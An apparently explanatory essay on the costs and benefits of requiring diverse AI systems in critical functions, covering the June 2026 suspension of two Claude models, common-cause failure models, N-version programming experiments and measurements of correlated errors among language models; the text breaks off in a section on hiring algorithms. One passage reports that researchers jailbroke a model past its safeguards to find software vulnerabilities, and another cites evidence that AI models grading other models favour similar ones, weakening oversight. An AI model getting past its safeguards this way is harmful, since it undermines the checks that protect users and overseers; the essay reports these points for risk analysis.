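# The costs and benefits of requiring diversity among AI systems in critical uses

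## What a diversity requirement asks for, and how AI systems fail together

A diversity requirement for AI is a rule, or a condition of public funding, that requires a critical function to use two or more AI systems that differ in ways meant to stop them failing together. The function might be reading hospital scans, screening bank payments, balancing a power grid or sorting benefits claims. When many organisations run such functions on the same system, or on systems that make the same mistakes, one fault can stop or mislead all of them at once.

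The argument against requiring diversity is mostly about cost. Two systems cost more than one to buy, test, secure and staff, and the second may well be worse than the first. A supplier with half the market also has half as many customers to spread its development costs over. Whether the requirement is worth the cost depends on how independent the systems are, which buyers often can't tell from the outside.

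### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released two new Claude models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity work by a small group of partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. The US Commerce Department had used export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar the company from giving any foreign national access, as Kahn (2026) reported. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and took effect at once. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not bar Americans, but they lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality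 in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, attributes the full shutdown to the cloud service that all customers shared, across which it was impractical to enforce a nationality rule selectively.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Nothing had malfunctioned, so customers could not have predicted the government's action from the model's reliability record.

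On 26 June the government let around 100 US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

Buying Fable 5 through a second cloud would not have kept a customer running through those 19 days, because both clouds supplied the same model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon's and Microsoft's AI platforms and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all lost the model at the same time, and running sessions began to fail. When the order was lifted, Anthropic still had to re-enable access separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

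An older model from the same supplier would have worked as a backup. The order named two models, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that all its others would stay available. One of them was Claude Opus 4.8, which is weaker but similar enough in use that Anthropic now routes requests to it whenever Fable 5's safeguards block them. Such a model is about the easiest backup to arrange because the contract, interface and vendor review stay the same. Switching may still require new checks against validation procedures, data-handling limits and sector rules, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. At a hospital or a bank, those checks could take longer than the outage unless staff had done them beforehand.

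A model from a second supplier would also have worked in June, and it would have protected against restrictions on Anthropic as a whole, which Opus 4.8 could not. Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Defense had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A customer that had to act on such a designation would lose every Claude model at once.

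But a second supplier also has limits, as the June case shows. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new deployments at every leading developer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But if the tests are right, other suppliers' customers were spared because the government had targeted one company, and a broader order could have taken down the backup the same evening. Buying abroad does not remove the problem either. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that a European or Chinese model has its own export-control exposure and government entanglements.

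The table shows how the three kinds of backup would fare against four things that could go wrong. Only the June order happened in the form shown, and the other rows are inferences from it.

| What goes wrong | Same model through a second cloud | Older model, same supplier | Model from a second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of June 2026 against two models | No help | Works | Works |
| A ban on the whole supplier | No help | No help | Works |
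| One strict standard for every new frontier model | No help | Probably works | Works only if that model is exempt |
| An outage at one cloud | Works | Works only if it runs elsewhere | Works only if it runs elsewhere |

The damage in June was probably small. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and Forrester thought it unlikely that companies had come to depend on it enough to be badly affected. The damage would have been greater if hospitals or payment systems had been running on the model for a year. The episode is therefore good evidence of how systems can fail together, but it doesn't show much about how harmful such a failure can be.

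### Redundancy, diversity and common-cause failure

Redundancy means having more than one system for a function, whether or not the systems differ. It works well against faults that occur at random. If a server burns out, another server with the same software takes over, and there's no particular reason for both to burn out in the same hour.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems at once from a single cause they share. Plain redundancy does nothing about these, and software is especially prone to them. Two identical pumps wear out at different times, because each has had its own history of heat, dirt and use. Two identical copies of a program have the same bugs from the day somebody installs them, and the input that defeats one will generally defeat the other. (AI models often add some randomness to their answers, so two copies may word a reply differently. They still have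 the same blind spots.)

Diversity means differences between the systems, chosen so that fewer causes can affect all of them. It is always diversity *with respect to some cause*. Two models from rival companies are diverse against an order that names one company, but not against a fire in the data centre that hosts both, or an error in a textbook that both developers used for training. A rule that only requires "two different systems" doesn't specify which shared causes matter, and a regulator has to decide that before anyone can check whether a given pair is different enough.

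### Losing service together and being wrong together

In June the models became unavailable, and all their users knew within hours. AI systems can also fail together while appearing to work well.

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report published by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen on 23 November 2026, centres on this distinction and uses two helpful terms for it. Concentration risk is the risk that many users lose service together because they depend on one supplier or component. Correlation risk is the risk that separate, working systems make the same wrong decision. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that two organisations with different AI products can encounter similar errors even when no shared supplier has an outage, because the products rely on comparable training information, assumptions or decision logic.

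Suppose two lenders use credit models from different vendors. If both models run on the same cloud service and it goes down, neither lender can process applications, which is a failure caused by concentration. The models can also have correlated errors. If both learned from loan records that understate the earnings of the self-employed, both will reject the same good borrowers month after month while every system appears to be working normally, and having a second vendor doesn't help.

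An outage is usually obvious right away. Correlated errors may surface only through claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits that accumulate at firms with no visible connection, according to Zurich, as reported in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). By then the errors may have continued for a long time. The damage may also be harder to undo when the AI is an agent, meaning a system that acts without a person approving each step. Someone can catch a wrong recommendation before acting on it, but an agent may have already sent a wrong payment by the time anyone notices.

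The report rests on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what worries people who manage risk professionally, though these lean heavily towards one insurance company. They don't measure how often AI systems fail together or what the failures cost. The report also sorts risks into four zones, by how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread, but the scheme is purely conceptual and includes no probabilities, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). The report's example of a shared dependency, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, had nothing directly to do with AI. The report therefore supports the claim that two mechanisms exist and need different remedies,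 but it doesn't establish how large either one is. Regulators still need to measure that, as do insurers, who may face many claims from one event.

Zurich recommends that organisations map what they depend on beyond their direct suppliers, and test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to an alternative or keep critical work going during a disruption. Netzwoche adds the option of carrying on without AI. The mapping has to come first, because a firm can't know whether its alternative is a real one until it knows what the alternative runs on.

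### The layers that systems share

AI products are built in layers, and two separate products can share the same lower layers. Six layers matter for a diversity requirement: chips, cloud, foundation model, training data, training method and application.

Chips and cloud data centres are the physical layers that AI systems share. A design flaw in a widely used chip could corrupt calculations for every model that runs on it. A halt in chip production has slower and milder effects, since existing chips keep working and the shortage only matters when users need more capacity. Cloud failures take effect faster. Most models run in data centres rented out by cloud providers, and when a region goes down, everything running there goes down too, regardless of who made the models. Sharing at these layers mostly creates concentration risk.

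A foundation model is a large general model on which developers build many products. Sharing one creates both risks. If a hospital's triage tool and discharge-planning tool come from two start-ups that rent the same foundation model, a suspension like the one in June stops both tools, and while the model is running, both inherit its misconceptions. The hospital may not know that the tools share a model, because its contracts name the start-ups but may not name the model.

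Training data and training method are harder to see and mostly create correlation risk. Developers draw on much the same public internet, books and code, so an error that is common in those sources can end up in models that share no owner, chip or cloud. Some developers also train new models on the output of older ones, which can pass mistakes from one company's models to another's. If several developers train their models by rewarding answers that human raters like, the models may all learn to sound confident when they should be hesitant, even if each developer used different raters and questions.

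The application consists of what the vendor or user adds to the model, such as instructions, databases, filters, and rules for when a person steps in. Two hospitals with different models can still fail together if both models use the same outdated table of drug interactions. Differences at this layer take little effort to create and are the easiest to mistake for independence. The same foundation model with a new name, screen, and instructions will look like a second system in a purchasing record.

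### Four jobs for several systems

People who call for several AI systems instead of one may have different purposes. The systems can serve as backups for each other, check each other, divide a sector's users among them so that the users don't all fail together, or raise the chance that at least one approach works. Each purpose needs a different kind of independence, and a rule written for one can be useless or harmful for another.

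A standby system takes over when the main one stops. It is the remedy for concentration risk, and it was what was needed in June. The standby can be worse than the main system as long as it is good enough to get through the gap, and it doesn't much matter if it makes the same mistakes. But the same event must not be able to remove both, and the switch must work in practice. A standby doesn't reduce correlation risk, because when the main system is confidently wrong, nobody knows there is a reason to switch.

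The remedy for that is checking, in which two systems handle the same case and any disagreement sends it to a person or a third system. The two systems need to make different errors, so lower-level sharing of data and methods becomes critical, and an older model from the same family is a weak choice. When both systems make the same mistake, their agreement makes it more credible than it would have been from one system alone. Checking also makes outages worse if nothing can proceed until both systems agree. If two unrelated systems each run on 99% of days, both are running on only about 98% of them. A bank that needed Fable 5 and a rival model to agree on every payment would have stopped processing payments on 12 June, even with the rival working normally.

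Spreading means that the organisations in a sector don't all use the same system, though each may still use only one. Suppose 100 hospitals rely on a single system that fails on 1% of days. The average loss is one hospital a day, in the form of a 1% chance of losing all 100. If the hospitals are instead divided evenly among four systems, each with the same 1% failure rate and no common causes of failure, the average loss is still one hospital a day. Some group of 25 will be down on almost 4% of days, so failures are more frequent, but the chance that all 100 go down on the same day falls to one in a hundred million. (No real systems are that independent, so the true figure would be a good deal higher.) Spreading is worth having when losing everything at once is far more than four times as bad as losing a quarter, for instance because neighbouring hospitals can take in patients from 25 hospitals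 but not from 100. A single hospital gains nothing, since it fails just as often as before, and it may have had to accept a system it liked less.

Trying several approaches creates diversity in development, but not necessarily in use. When nobody knows which method will produce a working system, a government can pay for more than one. If two projects each have an even chance of success and unrelated reasons for failing, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. The projects need to use different methods, because two teams with the same idea will probably fail for the same reason. If everyone then adopts the same successful system, the funding has achieved its aim, but there is no diversity in use, and hospitals are as exposed to one bad update as they would have been without the funding.

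## How much a second system reduces risk when failures are correlated

Suppose an AI system that reads hospital scans fails on one scan in 100, and a second system fails just as often but independently of the first. Both will fail on the same scan about once in 10,000, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If patients are harmed only when both fail, the second system cuts the risk a hundredfold, and a third such system would cut it another hundredfold.

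Most of the case for buying a second system rests on multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one system doesn't make a failure of the other any more likely. The benefit of a second system shrinks fast when failures are correlated.

### Failures from a shared cause

Reliability engineers often correct for this with the beta-factor model. The shared-failure fraction, beta (β), is the share of one system's failures that also strike the other because both depend on the same thing. The model treats all remaining failures as independent. If each system fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is then about

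βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each system fails with probability p = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures come from causes that disable both systems, then shared causes contribute 0.001 to the probability that both fail, and coincidence adds 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly ten times what it would be if failures were independent, but about a ninth of the failure probability of one system alone.

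| Shared-failure fraction | Chance that both fail | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 200 |
| 1 (same failures) | 0.01 | 100 |

Even a β of 0.01 doubles the joint failure rate. At 0.1, more than nine-tenths of the joint failures come from the shared cause, so adding a third system exposed to that cause only lowers the rate from 0.00108 to 0.00100. The hospital can't cut its risk by more than a factor of 1/β, or ten in this case, however many such systems it buys.

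Under the formula, making both systems twice as reliable would reduce the risk of both failing about as much as halving beta. But this assumes that the improvement removes shared failures as readily as others, which it may not. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can make each program more reliable while making the programs less diverse.

Researchers who study groups of AI models more often use the error correlation, rho (ρ), which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models AI agents as all right or all wrong together with probability ρ, and otherwise erring independently. When failures are rare, this gives almost the same joint failure rate as the beta-factor model with β = ρ.

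### Cases that are hard for every system

Two systems can also fail together without sharing a supplier, component or data, because some cases, such as a blurred scan, are hard for any reader.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, turned this idea into a model. They imagined the population of all programs that people might write to a given specification. The difficulty of a demand (one occasion on which the program has to work) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Two teams that never communicate amount to two random draws from the population. On any particular demand, the draws are independent, so the chance that both programs fail is the difficulty squared. Averaged over all demands, this gives

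chance that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The squared mean is the probability that both systems would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is the amount that correlation adds to that probability, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of scans are easy, with a failure probability of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.091. Each system still fails on average once in 100 scans (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01). The chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.00083, about eight times the 0.0001 expected if failures were independent. When one system fails, the scan has a 91% chance of being hard, which raises the other system's chance of failing from 1% to about 8%.

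A pair with a beta of about 0.07 would have the same joint failure rate, but the two models give different results when a third system is added. If the failures come from a shared cause, a third system hardly helps. If they come from difficult inputs, all three fail with probability 0.000075, so the third system cuts the risk by a further factor of 11. A buyer who knows only how often two systems fail together can't tell which cause is at work. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could capture joint failure, since the chance of it varies from one input to the next.

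They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they tried patterns they thought reasonable. In one, a program failed on average twice in 10,000 demands, and no demand caused more than 10% of programs to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion took 17 programs, but would have taken only five if the programs had failed independently. In another pattern, which they thought unlikely, voting made failure more likely. On demands that cause 60% of programs to fail, a majority vote of three programs fails about 65% of the time, and a vote of a very large group nearly always fails.

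The model describes averages over pairs of programs that people might have written, so it doesn't give the failure rate of any particular pair. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates doesn't give it either. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that somebody has to measure the pair itself. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, a tester needs about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, the tester needs about 46,000.

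### Systems with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's two teams draw from the same population, so they struggle with the same demands. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the formula becomes

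chance that both fail = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the scans that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose, in the scan example, that none of the 10% of scans that are hard for system A are among the 10% that are hard for system B. Each system still fails once in 100 scans, but the probability that both fail on the same scan is now 0.000019, or about once in 53,000. If half of A's hard scans are also hard for B, that probability is 0.00042, which is half the rate for two systems with identical hard scans but four times the rate if their failures were independent.

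Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, and say the result may prove a mathematical curiosity. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. The more dependable result is that two equally good methods with different weaknesses do better than one method used twice, even when their hard cases mostly overlap.

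The condition that the two systems be equally good matters. Suppose system B fails on 30% of its own hard scans and 10% of all others, or 12% overall. Its hard scans don't overlap with A's, and the covariance between their failures is negative. Yet the pair fails with probability 0.0010, against 0.0008 for two systems of type A, because B fails too often on the scans that A also gets wrong. A rule that requires a different system regardless of quality could leave a hospital with a less reliable pair than it would have chosen itself.

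### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. It tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Advocates of the technique expected programs written independently to fail independently.

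Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. The two researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared every answer with that of a trusted reference program.

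Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the result was so far past that threshold that chance is not a serious explanation.

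The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Several others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the possible arrangements. The shared mistakes appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

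Redundancy still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in the million tests, and a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that a vote of three would have failed about once. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17, rather than the several hundred expected under independence. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs. But part of the benefit of adding programs is protection against a bad choice, since a buyer who picked one program at random could have got the worst, which failed 9,656 times.

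Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the experiment for years. They argued that the programming was casual, there were too few acceptance tests, and the programs were too small, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare.

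Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting only identical faults misses some shared failures. They added that a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities, whose team included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion as theirs. Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on independence. The criticism about size is stronger, but it applies to all the experiments, and they had already said that their result might not extend to other programs.

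*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still described the correlation of faults as "a debatable topic". *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI and also rejected independence.

One of the critics' objections was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when its programs make similar mistakes, because three different wrong answers leave no majority. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which most of the programs failed, reasoning that a system that produces no answer hasn't done its job. Each definition is reasonable for some uses. A payment system can hold a suspicious payment until somebody checks it, but an aircraft's flight controls can't wait. Eckhardt and Lee, who were thinking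 of flight control, also assumed that there was no safe state to stop in.

### Averaging several judgements

Some systems produce estimates that users can average, such as a patient's risk of relapse. How much a second system helps then depends on how much of the error averages out.

Suppose k systems make errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

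(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With n fully independent systems, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of systems:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, the effective number of independent systems, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies this formula to panels of AI judges and identifies 1 + (k − 1)ρ as the design effect from statistics. Survey researchers use it because ten people from one village tell them less than ten people from across a country.

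| Error correlation | 2 systems | 3 systems | 5 systems | 10 systems | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten systems are worth less than two independent ones, and measured correlations can be higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.6 and above between models that estimated unfamiliar quantities.

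The formula leaves out any error that every system makes on every case. If all the models underestimate the risk of relapse by five points, so does their average. The correlation doesn't reflect this error because it measures how errors vary around their mean.

The formula for the effective number of systems measures how well averaging reduces ordinary errors, so it is the wrong formula for a backup, which is meant to prevent the rare case where both systems fail together. Even a small correlation can make that case many times more common, though it does little harm to averaging. At a correlation of 0.1, two systems have an effective number of 1.8, close to the 2 they would have if they were independent. But if each fails once in 100 uses, the same correlation makes them about 11 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent.

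### Backup, voting and stopping on disagreement

The harm from correlated failures therefore depends on how an organisation combines its systems. The table compares three arrangements for the scan example, in which each system fails on 1,000 of every 100,000 scans. It assumes yes-or-no answers, so two systems that are both wrong about a scan always agree.

| Per 100,000 scans | Independent failures | Same hard cases | Different hard cases |
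|---|---|---|---|
| One system: failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Backup, two systems: both fail | 10 | 83 | 2 |
| Majority vote of three: wrong answers | 30 | 234 | 6 |
| Stop if two disagree: wrong answers that get through | 10 | 83 | 2 |
| Stop if two disagree: scans stopped | 1,980 | 1,834 | 1,996 |

A second system reduces risk most when it serves as a backup, because only one of the two has to work. A wrong answer gives no signal to switch systems, so this arrangement can protect against wrong answers only when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Littlewood and colleagues describe nuclear protection systems in which either of two channels can shut the reactor down. A dangerous condition gets through only if both channels miss it, but either one can also cause a needless shutdown. If each independently raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days, the plant shuts down needlessly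 on nearly 2% of them. Similarly, if two systems read scans and a flag from either sends the patient for more tests, fewer tumours are missed but up to twice as many healthy people are called back.

Voting doesn't require anyone to know which system is right, and it never has to stop. But it needs three systems and fails more often than a backup arrangement with two, because two wrong systems can outvote the correct one. When the systems find the same cases hard, voting cuts errors by a factor of about four, compared with more than 30 if their failures were independent.

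Littlewood and colleagues warn that diversity can even make a vote worse. For example, three small groups of scans, X, Y and Z, might each make up 0.5% of the total. System A always fails on X and Y, B on Y and Z, and C on X and Z. Each system alone fails on 1% of scans. On each scan in these groups, exactly two systems fail, so a majority vote is wrong on 1.5% of all scans. At least one system is right on every scan, so the three would work perfectly as backups if somebody could tell which to trust. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 90%, though at least one model was right on 98%.

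Stopping when two systems disagree turns most errors into delays. When the systems find the same cases hard, 83 wrong answers per 100,000 scans get through, down from 1,000 with one system. The systems disagree on another 1,834 scans, about one in 55, and each of these needs a person or some other way of deciding. In half of them the first system was right, so for the hospital they are false alarms. Correlation also lowers the number of stops, from 1,980 with independent failures to 1,834, so the alarm count is a misleading measure of quality. If a supplier retrains one system to behave more like the other, staff will see fewer disagreements and may take this for an improvement, when more errors are getting through unnoticed.

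Stopping when two systems disagree suits functions that have a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson mention railway signals around Gothenburg that turned red if two programs disagreed, and the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, where a disagreement disconnected the system and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Where work has to continue, someone must decide in advance how to settle a disagreement. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, their guidance on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov say the choices are to add a third channel or to trust one channel more than the other. Their test vehicle, a converted golf cart, measured distances with a laser sensor and a pair of cameras. It relied on the laser and used the cameras as a check, which gives up some of the benefit of having two channels.

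Real answers are often more complex than yes or no, which changes the figures in both directions. If there are many ways to be wrong, two failing systems may give different wrong answers, which a comparison will catch. But two correct systems may also differ. In an earlier trial of the missile program, programs that did the same sums in a different order got very slightly different results and so appeared to have failed. Knight and Leveson avoided this by giving all their programmers the same routine for comparing numbers. There is no such simple routine for comparing discharge summaries or legal advice written by two AI systems. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and if another AI model makes that decision, its errors may also be correlated with those of the two systems.

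## How far today's AI systems make the same mistakes

Different AI models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent, even when the models come from rival companies. Several groups of researchers have measured this overlap since 2025, mostly in language models. Their figures are hard to compare because some researchers count how often two models give the same wrong answer, others measure how strongly the models' errors are correlated, and others count how often every model in a group is wrong at once.

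### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. Most of its data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, the average was 60%. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a leaderboard from the AI company Hugging Face, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the average was 42%, against 12.7% by chance.

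Random picking understates how often independent models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 60% of those who err and the other two attract 20% each, two models that err independently will agree 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). Part of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. A hospital that compares two systems' answers will miss the shared errors whatever their cause. The rate at which models agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it can't stand in for beta or rho in the earlier formulas.

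The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models had different developers and architectures (internal designs). Some pairs made nearly identical errors for no known reason. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, for example, but the two gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer would have gained almost no variety by using both.

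Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and err independently. Both are right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so they agree on 81.3%. The measure, called CAPA, is

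(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Zero means that they agree no more than independent models would. (The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also picks up differences in confidence.)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Faulty answer keys could explain some of it, since two excellent models will both be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's errors as it improves.

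Similarity also affects how well one model can check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

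### Errors in forecasts

For systems that produce estimates, such as a patient's risk of relapse, the useful measure is the correlation between their errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with outcomes that were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77.

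Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, the standard formula for the effective number of systems gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.18. Spiro's 1.3 is 1/0.77, which is the upper limit for any number of models with this correlation. Consulting all three was therefore even closer to consulting one than Spiro's estimate suggests.

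However, a correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models shared avoidable mistakes, because luck affects every forecaster's error in the same way. If three people each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, all three are off by half, and none has made a mistake. The Metaculus community's forecasts give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If the community's forecasts were the best possible and the models had departed from them independently, the models' errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5. The rest of the 0.77 would then come from mistakes that the models shared. For example, all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

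Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely cases of this, and leaving them out raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78. The models were also given only each question's title and background, so some of their shared error may reflect news that none of them had. All three models are also old by now. The study is good evidence that buying from three leading companies didn't produce three independent forecasters, but weaker evidence about the exact correlation among current models.

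### Questions that defeat every model

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted how often all of them failed on the same question. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while the best single model failed on 16.4%. Nearly a third of its failures were on problems that every other model also failed, so no method of voting or switching between models could have fixed them.

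Chen used the correlations between pairs of models to predict how often all the models would fail on the same problem, but the prediction was too low. It came from a Gaussian copula, a statistical model also used in finance to estimate how many loans will default together, which predicted that all the models would fail on about 2% of the problems. The copula was accurate for two models, but its predictions fell further below the actual rate as the group grew.

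How often pairs of systems fail together doesn't determine how often a larger group does. In the earlier example of three systems, each failed on 1% of scans and each pair failed together on 0.5%, but at least one system was always right. Suppose instead that all three fail on the same 0.5% of scans, and each also fails alone on another 0.5%. The failure rates for each system and each pair are the same as before, and so are the pairwise correlations, but all three systems now fail together on 0.5% of scans. Anyone who plans to use three or more systems therefore has to count the cases that all of them get wrong.

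Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also look like a problem that no model can solve. Chen found shared failures in programming too, where all 18 models tested failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

The format of the questions also made a large difference. On 79 graduate-level science questions, there was no multiple-choice question that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed on ten. Multiple choice hides shared failures because somebody in a large group usually guesses correctly. If 52 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about one in three million. Most real work doesn't come with a list of options, so the leaderboards probably make it look rarer than it is for every system to fail. (A panel of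 five AI models graded the written answers, and their own errors may be correlated, although they mostly agreed with one another.)

### One vendor's hiring algorithms

Evidence from algorithms in real use is much scarcer than leaderboard results on exam questions, and the best of it comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and an algorithm (not a language model) used the results to recommend them or not. Pymetrics used 555 algorithms for 1,746 positions, often applying the same one to several positions.

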